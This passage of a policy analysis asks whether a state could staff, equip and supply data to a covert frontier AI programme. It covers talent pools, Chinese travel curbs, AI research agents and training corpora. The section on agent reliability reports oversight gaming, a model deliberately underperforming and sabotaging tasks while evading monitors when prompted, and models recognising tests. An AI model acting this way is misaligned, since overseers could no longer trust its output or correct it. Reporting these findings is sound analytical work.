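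The number of people a state needs depends on its aim. About 40 competent people, including perhaps ten who have trained large models before, might be enough to follow a published recipe. This is probably optimistic for a general-purpose model, since IQuest-Coder-V1 is a specialised one. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek credited between 168 and 270 people on strong general models, excluding DeepSeek's business staff, though smaller teams might also have succeeded. A figure of 300 is therefore cautious for a state that wants to keep pace with such models. It includes some spare staff, whom a secret employer needs because it can't replace people quickly. Author lists give no reliable estimate of how many people a state would need to go beyond the frontier.

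A programme with few chips may have no use for 300 people. If it has a thousand H100s and half of them are busy with a long training run, the other half can run about 60 experiments at a time on eight chips each, which was enough hardware for around half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Some people would be building datasets and environments, but many researchers would be waiting for chips. With a hundred thousand hidden H100s, the same 300 people could be too few.

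### How many people could do the work

Estimates of the world's pool of AI talent range from hundreds to tens of millions, mainly because they count different people. Scher and colleagues add up the author lists of six models, from GPT-5 to Kimi K2, and get 2,708. They raise this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to be counted. They think a few hundred of these people are critical to frontier development. Their wider definitions include about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, around a million employees of the main chip companies, and anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI, who could number tens of millions. For the last group they cite the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and the 4.8 million students who have taken a well-known online course in machine learning.

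Scher and Thiergart count only "hundreds to thousands" of experts, even though they include people who can design or manufacture advanced chips. Scher later settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. That seems a sensible estimate of how many people could fill most places in a team. The figure of 5,000 leaves out capable engineers who work elsewhere, while most people who have taken an online course couldn't contribute to a large training run without years more study. The conference figure includes many people who work on unrelated problems and misses many good engineers who never attend.

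However, no single definition fits every job. A team of 300 could draw most of its members from the pool of tens of thousands, but the few who direct the pre-training have to come from the pool of hundreds. An analyst who uses only the larger pool will underestimate how hard it is to hire these leaders. Using only the smaller pool will lead to the wrong conclusion that the whole team is impossible to assemble.

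The pool can also grow quickly. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, says that a large part of China's AI elite emerged only after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so working companies produced these specialists in less than four years. A research ban would stop this open training. People who already had the skills would gradually get out of practice, and a covert programme would have to teach its own newcomers. If legal development continued, as in *AI 2040*, permitted companies would keep training people the state could later recruit.

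### China's researchers

The author lists also give a rough figure for China. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 account for 544 of the 2,708 people that Scher and colleagues counted, or 20%. If the same share holds more widely, China has about 1,000 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies and about 6,000 of the 30,000 people in the world pool. The share could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Google's exceptionally long list and the omission of all other Chinese developers push it down, while the omission of large American developers pushes it up.

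A state suspected of running a covert programme might lose access to foreign universities and companies, so it matters whether its researchers and engineers trained at home. China can evidently train capable frontier researchers without foreign help. Johnston and Zegart found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace, or 53.5%, had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. A year earlier it was 111 of 201, according to a policy brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

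The most experienced people at DeepSeek have spent more time abroad than the average suggests. Only 10 of the 31 researchers named on every paper had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with some American affiliation were also the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, though citations partly reflect a researcher's age and a few famous papers can raise an average considerably. Most of the 80 now work in China. In the 2025 data, 49 researchers had held an American post, and the Hoover Institution notes that most had stayed for a year or less. At that time, 171 of the 201 traceable authors were at Chinese institutions and 15 had an employer in the United States.

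Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China by the 2026 update. Johnston and Zegart add that a longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there, but only 13 people had spent five years or more in the country, too few to establish much. All of these figures describe a single company, whose staff may be unusual.

### Staffing a team in secret

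A secret programme can't recruit from all of its country's researchers and engineers. Anyone who joins stops publishing and no longer does the permitted job that colleagues expect. This is more noticeable for a well-known researcher than for a junior engineer, so the people with the rarest skills tend to be the hardest to employ secretly. Foreigners are harder still, because even those who decline a job offer learn that the programme exists, and they are outside the state's control.

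Security vetting rules out more people and delays the rest. DeepSeek's most accomplished authors are those with American experience, and security officials would probably examine them most closely. Vetting delays the founding team only once, but it becomes a lasting burden if jobs stay vacant for several months whenever a replacement needs clearance.

Some researchers would also refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and that fewer would do work that has become illegal and shameful. Scher uses similar reasoning to guess that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but that guess concerns research as a whole. It shouldn't be applied directly to the number of people a government could hire for its own secret programme, because the government can promise staff that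 they won't face prosecution at home and can present the work as a patriotic duty.

An agreement would also make recruitment easier in one respect, because it would put many researchers out of work. Governments faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 they established the International Science and Technology Center to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for offering incentives to AI researchers. Without such a scheme, a covert employer would face less competition for staff than any AI company does today.

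### What a state can command

China's recent travel curbs show how far a government can go to keep AI researchers within reach. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that top researchers have been asked to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

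*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting from late September, says that the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. China had previously imposed such travel limits mainly on executives of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. The limits are still not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the families of all restricted staff face the same rule. These accounts depend on anonymous sources.

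The government has also acted publicly, with regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026 and allow it to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology import and export rules. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says the relevant terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases.

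Earlier in the year, China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The Spectator's *China's theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026), a commentary hostile to the Chinese government, reports that the authorities barred Manus's two founders from leaving the country, although employees had already moved into Meta's Singapore office. It quotes a consultant who took the decision to mean that China won't let American companies buy any of its AI talent or technology.

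None of this is evidence that China has ordered anyone to work on a secret project. The measures keep skilled people in the country and out of foreign companies, which preserves the pool that a covert programme would draw on, but they don't ensure that unwilling researchers would do good work. They may shrink the pool in the long run, since Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before the state takes an interest in them.

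The American government has fewer powers over people, though Scher and colleagues list several over information. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, agencies can forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions. To staff a covert programme, the United States would probably have to rely on persuasion and money. It did so after the Second World War, when a secret project called Overcast, and later Paperclip, brought German rocket engineers into government jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the project as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well.

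### Subtracting the team from the pool

The table shows what percentage of each talent pool a team of 300 would use up. It assumes that the number of critical people is 300, that "tens of thousands" means 30,000, and that China has roughly 20% of the world's total. It also includes a hypothetical state with 1% of the total and no frontier laboratories.

| Who counts | World | China | State with 1% |
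|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier work | 300 (100%) | 60 (500%) | 3 (10,000%) |
| Technical staff of leading companies | 5,000 (6%) | 1,000 (30%) | 50 (600%) |
| Scher's overall figure | 30,000 (1%) | 6,000 (5%) | 300 (100%) |
| Attendees of top conferences | 70,000 (0.4%) | 14,000 (2%) | 700 (43%) |

Secrecy raises these percentages because it shrinks the pool of recruits. If only one person in four is willing, acceptable to the security service and able to leave a job without attracting attention, China's pool of 6,000 falls to 1,500, and the team would need a fifth of them. The 1,000 who work at companies fall to 250, too few to fill the team. The one-in-four figure is invented, but even with a generous one, a hidden programme would compete with China's own companies for the same people.

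The claim that a few hundred researchers are enough, and that every major power has them, is largely right for the United States and China. *DeepSeek-V4* shows that 270 researchers and engineers can build a strong model, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which urges the United States to protect its lead, accepts that China has the "technical talent base" to be a genuine competitor. Neither country would have to abandon a covert programme for lack of staff, although losing 300 good people might noticeably slow its legal laboratories. The claim is much less certain for other major powers. The companies that Scher and colleagues counted are all American or Chinese, and a country with thousands of good software engineers may still have almost nobody who has led a large training run.

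The opposite view is that a small elite produces most of the progress, so the number of ordinary engineers hardly matters. Luan's guess and some of the citation figures support this. OpenAI's report on the safety of its o1 model had 265 authors, who averaged 4,403 citations but had a median of 338, according to Stanford HAI, because a few people had very high counts. In Johnston and Zegart's 2025 study, the median across all the DeepSeek authors was 249, not far below OpenAI's. DeepSeek's 31 long-standing members averaged 1,554, with a median of 501. DeepSeek thus built strong models with fewer very highly cited researchers.

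However, citations are a poor measure of who makes a model work, and DeepSeek's team could read what leading researchers had published. Its record suggests that a team can follow closely behind the leaders without many elite researchers, but doesn't show that such a team could overtake them. If the elite view is correct, a covert programme that aims to lead needs perhaps 20 exceptional people among its 300. In China, that would be a third of the 60 in the table, and the country's companies would struggle without them.

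The imaginary state with 1% of the world's researchers has only three people of this kind, so it could not lead without recruiting abroad. It could still follow a published recipe with a team of 40. That would take 13% of its 300 capable engineers, or just over half of the 75 available if only one in four could join.

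## How far AI research assistants can replace scarce staff

AI agents, models that can run code and use other software for hours without help, already do work that a covert programme would otherwise have to hire people for. They might let a state with few experienced engineers run a much larger research effort than its staff could run alone. Whether they can depends on which jobs the agents can do, which models the state can get, how many of the hidden chips the agents use, and how much checking their work needs.

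### What agents do at each stage of research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop. It divides AI research between scientists, who choose ideas, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and engineers, who write code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding.

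Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed later account, describing the company's own use of its Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, regardless of quality.

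Agents are also very good at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task suits agents well because a computer can score every attempt. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that some gains of this type run out quickly. For example, a kernel that already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

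The evidence on debugging is mixed. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. But Cunningham and colleagues report that models still have low pass rates on complex debugging problems in the developers' own tests. Anthropic picked its example because it went well, so the tests are a better guide to how often agents succeed. But agents are improving fast. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

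Agents can also come up with ideas. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of them worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after a total of 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. A hidden team that can run only small experiments would have the same difficulty transferring its agents' discoveries to larger models.

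AI research assistants are weakest at judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so this doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers. Anthropic still sees large gaps in how well Claude chooses goals, and thinks people are better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

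AI agents are least able to replace the people who are hardest to find, those who can direct a large training run. This is a problem for a state with few experts. Agents can take over much of the work of writing kernels, running experiments and building environments, but many engineers could learn to do that work anyway. One company employee at the 2025 workshop was using AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone.

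### How much more people produce with AI

The largest estimates come from workers' own reports. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold.

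Records of actual work show smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed, and they reached that target after ten months. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used the tools, but grew with practice to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest controls. The developers chose when to start, so the exact effect is uncertain.

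The company paid for unlimited use of commercial tools, which a programme with a fixed stock of chips can't provide. The gain was also mostly in newer code, with very little in old code. A covert programme that starts from scratch might therefore benefit more than one that inherits a laboratory's old software, though that software would be useful for other reasons.

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

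They attribute this to the human work between writing code and releasing it, such as review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at each stage is 0.25, which means AI output is a very poor replacement for the human effort that follows it. If the two have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code raises the output of the next stage by only 26%.

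A covert programme doesn't release software to the public, so the 30% doesn't apply to it directly. Its nearest equivalent to a release is a training method that works in a large run, which also takes a lot of testing and judgement after someone has written the code. If AI makes each person between 1.3 and 2 times as productive, a state could replace a team of 300 with one of about 150 to 230. At the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, 75 would be enough, but that seems too optimistic for planning. Whatever the gain, the programme would still need the same number of experienced people to lead the work.

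### Which models the state could use

Open-weight models are the easiest assistants to get. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to the trade publication R&D World, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December.

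The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, and Scher describes the open-source community's knowledge as "perhaps several months behind". According to Anthropic, the length of task that frontier models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. A model six months behind on that trend could handle tasks only about a third as long. It would still be a strong assistant, because the open-weight models of late 2026 would roughly match the frontier models of that spring, when Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain. This comparison is loose, since models with similar test scores can differ in how useful they are for research.

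A state with frontier laboratories could have research assistants stronger than any available to the public, since Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A state could also steal a model's weights. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. Developers are trying to improve it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports encryption and tighter access controls for the weights of what was then the company's most capable model, but there is no public test of whether these would stop an intelligence agency.

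A recent model is not necessarily a good AI researcher. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper versions of Astra, did not reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. An open-weight model of similar strength would presumably not reach it either.

An agreement could try to keep future models from becoming good at this work. Scher suggests that code might be limited to 5% of a new model's training data, and that inspectors could test each model's skill at AI research. But Scher adds that tests cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Such rules would also not affect models that states had already downloaded, so a covert programme would still have those assistants.

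### What agents cost in hidden chips

Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, but AI agents also need chips to run on. In a covert programme, these come out of the same stock as the chips for experiments and training.

Anthropic's project on weak supervisors suggests roughly how much agent labour a programme could run. The project used about $18,000 of compute over 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for an H100, each agent used the equivalent of 7.5 H100s. A programme with 1,000 H100s could therefore run about 67 agents on half of them. Running day and night, the agents would work around 11,200 hours a week, the same as 280 people working 40 hours each. The other 500 chips would be left for large training runs.

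Token prices imply a much lower figure for the thinking alone. R&D World reports that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so $22.50 would buy 1.5 million tokens. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each active parameter. Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters and uses 10% of an H100's peak speed, a low share because text generation is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. One H100 would then produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, and an agent that wrote 1.5 million tokens an hour would need only 0.4 of a chip.

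| | H100s per agent | Agents on 500 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| From the cost of Anthropic's project | 7.5 | 67 |
| From token output alone | 0.4 | 1,200 |

The first row's estimate is probably too high for the agents' thinking alone, because the cost covers all of the project's compute and may include a profit margin. The second is too low, because it leaves out the files and logs that agents have to read and the experiments they run. A large model also has to be spread over several chips to fit into memory, even if only one agent is using it. The first row is the safer guide for research that involves training models.

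Companies evidently think that agents are worth the chips they use. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the new share, but it can't exceed 100%, so the earlier share must have been at most 1%. A company can buy more chips when its agents prove useful, but a covert programme would have to take them from experiments or training.

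### The tasks that still need people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and people must do the rest. If people can't keep up with their tasks, extra AI labour adds little. For example, Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as a researcher. Many copies of a weak model are similarly unlikely to replace a strong one.

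In the model, L is the number of human researchers and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot rise above

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. With half of the tasks automated, the ceiling is about six times what the researchers could do alone, and with 80% automated it is about 62 times. The table applies the full formula to a covert team of 40 people and expresses everything in human researchers, so that "1,000" means AI labour equal to that of a thousand researchers on the tasks AI can do.

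| AI labour | Capacity with 50% of tasks automated | Capacity with 80% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 700 |
| 10,000 | 230 | 1,700 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour less than doubles the team's capacity. When AI can do 80%, the limit is much higher, but a programme with few chips can't get near it. A programme with a thousand hidden H100s would probably be closest to the top row, where automating more tasks helps only slightly because it spreads the same chips over more work. The agents would still triple the capacity of 40 people, if an hour of an agent's work were as good as an hour of a researcher's.

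Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips, which is roughly the position of a covert programme. That requires AI to keep taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and each chip to yield more and more research. With estimates based on recent progress, this happened in 49% of the simulations. Research output per chip was usually the weaker of the two factors. Cunningham and colleagues are more doubtful about the present. They calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive, and that the gain since early 2025 has been about 9% per point, even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is right.

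In Tadepalli's model, the condition for lasting acceleration doesn't depend on the starting number of researchers or chips. A small hidden programme could therefore accelerate in principle, though from a slower start. But the model by design leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which a covert programme is likely to run short of. So the 49% is not the chance that a hidden cluster could set off an intelligence explosion.

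### Whether agents are reliable enough

When AI agents write more code, people have more to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no obvious damage in the period studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of proposed changes by the end of the study. The more signs of automation, the less often a second person reviewed the work. Automated reviewers help, but one that Anthropic tested on its own past changes would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public chatbot site.

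Mistakes in research can be harder to notice than crashes in a product. An agent may report a better training method when it has only found a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI checks its models for a related fault it calls oversight gaming, in which a model thinks about how it will be graded and then acts in a way that makes the result misleading.

If agents made independent mistakes, people could check a sample of the results and estimate how many were wrong. But a small programme would probably run many copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake. That mistake could spoil a whole line of research, and other copies would be poor at catching it. If a training run of 10^24 FLOP relied on a false result, it could waste a month of computing on a thousand H100s.

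Models may also do worse work on purpose. When OpenAI's testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes avoided detection when asked to sabotage a task. Its written reasoning was also less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI got most of these results by telling the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it would do so unprompted. A covert programme would still have a particular reason to worry, because a model might deliberately underperform on work that breaks an international agreement. The programme could then lose much of its agents' output without anyone realising.

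Astra did better in a simulation of ordinary work: on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. But Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made Apollo's tests less informative. Leading companies have specialists who work on such problems. A covert programme would have to move people from other work to these problems, or accept more undetected failures.

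### Whether compute becomes the only scarce input

Scher argues that AI research needs both human experts and compute until models become sufficiently capable, but that "after that point, only compute is needed". If this is right, a state with no experienced researchers could then be as dangerous as one with hundreds if both had the same hidden chips, and analysts could stop counting researchers.

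Models had not reached that point by late 2026. Anthropic has some of the best models and more experience than almost anyone in using them for research, but its staff still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Those at the 2025 workshop mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Anthropic's argument for rapid progress is that most advances come from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. That is plausible for small improvements, but a covert programme has to choose its experiments more carefully than a company with plenty of chips, so it relies more on the judgement that agents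 lack.

Even after that point, a hidden project would need the weights of a capable model as well as unmonitored chips, as Scher notes elsewhere in the same paper. How hard the weights would be to get depends heavily on when the agreement came into force. If capable models already existed, the state might only have to download or steal one. If they did not, and new models stopped appearing, the state would have to build the automated researcher itself, using human researchers.

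AI agents could come closest to replacing scarce staff in a state that wants to follow a published recipe. Most of that work is engineering, and agents could do enough of it to shrink a team of 40 to perhaps 20 or 30. The team would still need about ten people who had trained large models before. A state with 1% of the world's researchers, including about three people able to lead frontier work, could use agents to make up for missing programmers. It would have much more trouble using them to replace missing leaders, because few of its people could tell whether the agents' advice was any good.

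## Finding training data for a secret frontier model

A secret programme needs training data whether people or agents do its research. Most of the text that developers use in pre-training is public, and a state can copy it before signing an agreement. The tasks and expert work used in post-training are harder to obtain, because companies own much of this material and because it becomes less useful as the model improves.

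### How much text a training run needs

By the usual rule, a run with N parameters and D tokens takes C = 6 × N × D FLOP. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, summarise the Chinchilla rule as 20 tokens for every parameter. Substituting N = D ÷ 20 gives C = 0.3 × D², and so

D = √(C ÷ 0.3)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, for a model with roughly 900 billion parameters. A run with ten times the computation needs only about three times as much text.

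Recent models use far more text than this. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, was trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token. That is about 670 training tokens per active parameter, in a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP. Developers often train a smaller model on extra text because smaller models cost less to run. The table shows both ratios and how long each run would take on a thousand H100s at 40% of their peak.

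| Training run (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at V4-Pro's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 1.8 trillion | 11 trillion |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 5.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 18 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 58 trillion | 330 trillion |

So a programme with a thousand hidden H100s will never need more than the first two rows. The last two matter only for a state with tens of thousands of hidden chips or more.

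### What anyone can download

Several organisations give away cleaned collections of web text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts FineWeb, a collection of English web pages, at more than 18.5 trillion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts DCLM-RefinedWeb, which contains many near-duplicates, at 24 trillion tokens and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC at 6.3 trillion.

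These sizes can't be added together, because all three collections draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, most of which a developer would want to discard. DeepSeek's own corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens is larger than any of the three.

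Storage is not an obstacle. At roughly four bytes per token, FineWeb takes up about 75 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Anyone who downloaded a dataset can also keep training on it after it is taken offline, as is the case with the Pile, an older public corpus.

Quality is a bigger problem than quantity. In most of its comparisons, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* keeps only the best tenth of the tokens. A tenth of DCLM-RefinedWeb is 2.4 trillion tokens, which is enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run at 20 tokens per parameter but not for a 10^25 FLOP run. Some kinds of data are scarcer still, such as the good code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English mentioned in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). StarCoderData, a well-known public collection of code, has only about 250 billion tokens.

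Mathematics and code are core parts of DeepSeek's training corpus, and for V4 it put particular effort into scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents. A state may be better placed than a company to gather such material, since it controls archives and libraries and has little reason to worry about copyright if it is already breaking a treaty. A developer that wanted to respect copyright could start with Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens that purportedly contains no proprietary data.

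Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. On those trends, companies working openly will run short of text long before a covert programme does, because the programme's stock of chips is fixed.

### Reading the same text more than once

A developer short of good text can train on it repeatedly. The standard account of what this costs comes from a 2023 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, who treated each further pass over the same text as worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the text is worth

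U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

fresh tokens, where R* is a constant that says how slowly the value fades. With R* at 15, for example, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text and sixteen are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the experimental result in similar terms: up to about four passes do almost no harm, useful gains continue until about 16, and there are none after 40.

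The formula cannot describe overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that each additional pass did more damage than the last, and that larger models suffered more. In the simplest version of their law, repetition adds a penalty to the loss of

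P × R × N ÷ U

where P is a constant. They then tested the advice that follows from a fuller version. Given 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 law recommends a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes, whereas theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better) of 17.7 against 19.3.

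The penalty they found for repeating data depends heavily on the ratio N ÷ U, which was 4.4 in the winning test model. A run of 10^26 FLOP with four passes over 4.6 trillion tokens would have a ratio of about 0.2, and under the simple law its penalty would be about a fifteenth of the test model's. This assumes that P is the same for a model several hundred times larger, which nobody has shown. Still, four passes look safe. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes over Nemotron-CC alone would supply enough text for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and four over FineWeb would supply enough for 10^27. At V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10^26 would need nearly six passes over FineWeb and one of 10^27 would need 18, so a programme of that size would do better to train a model with more active parameters on less text.

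Better settings also help. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, making memorising harder. Kim and colleagues tuned the weight decay, trained several models separately on only 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They estimated that with unlimited compute this would match the standard recipe's performance with a fifth of the data.

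For most of a covert programme's text this is the wrong trade, because it uses scarce chips to save text the programme already has. It could be worthwhile for a small specialised collection. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further in mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the ordinary method did with 73 billion.

### Rewriting text with a model

Synthetic data is text that a model has written. Much of it rephrases what people wrote. For example, 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens come from a model that rephrased web pages. For a later model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used five instructions to rephrase fairly high-quality web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, its staff noticed that the quality-grading software had rated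 translated advertisements and small talk highly.

Such mistakes are one reason to limit synthetic text. Another is model collapse, a gradual loss of quality and variety when models learn from other models' output. To avoid this, DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data. A developer can filter out these pages and still train on documents rephrased by a model, because it chose the originals and knows what they contain, while a page of automatic text from the web could contain anything.

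Rewriting text takes chip time. At the speed assumed earlier for AI agents, 1,000 tokens a second per H100, a thousand H100s would need 23 days to write 2 trillion tokens, nearly as long as they would need for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model would be faster. A state can avoid most of this computation by downloading text that Nvidia has already rewritten.

### Making tasks for reinforcement learning

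Post-training needs less data, but the data takes more work to produce. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build reinforcement learning environments. A typical environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model can click and type. Each task adds to this an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that compares the result with the right answer. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks. In coding, an environment is often a single software project with a bug to fix, and the grader runs the project's tests.

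Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, though a few cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a simple copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute in 2026 at about $19 billion.

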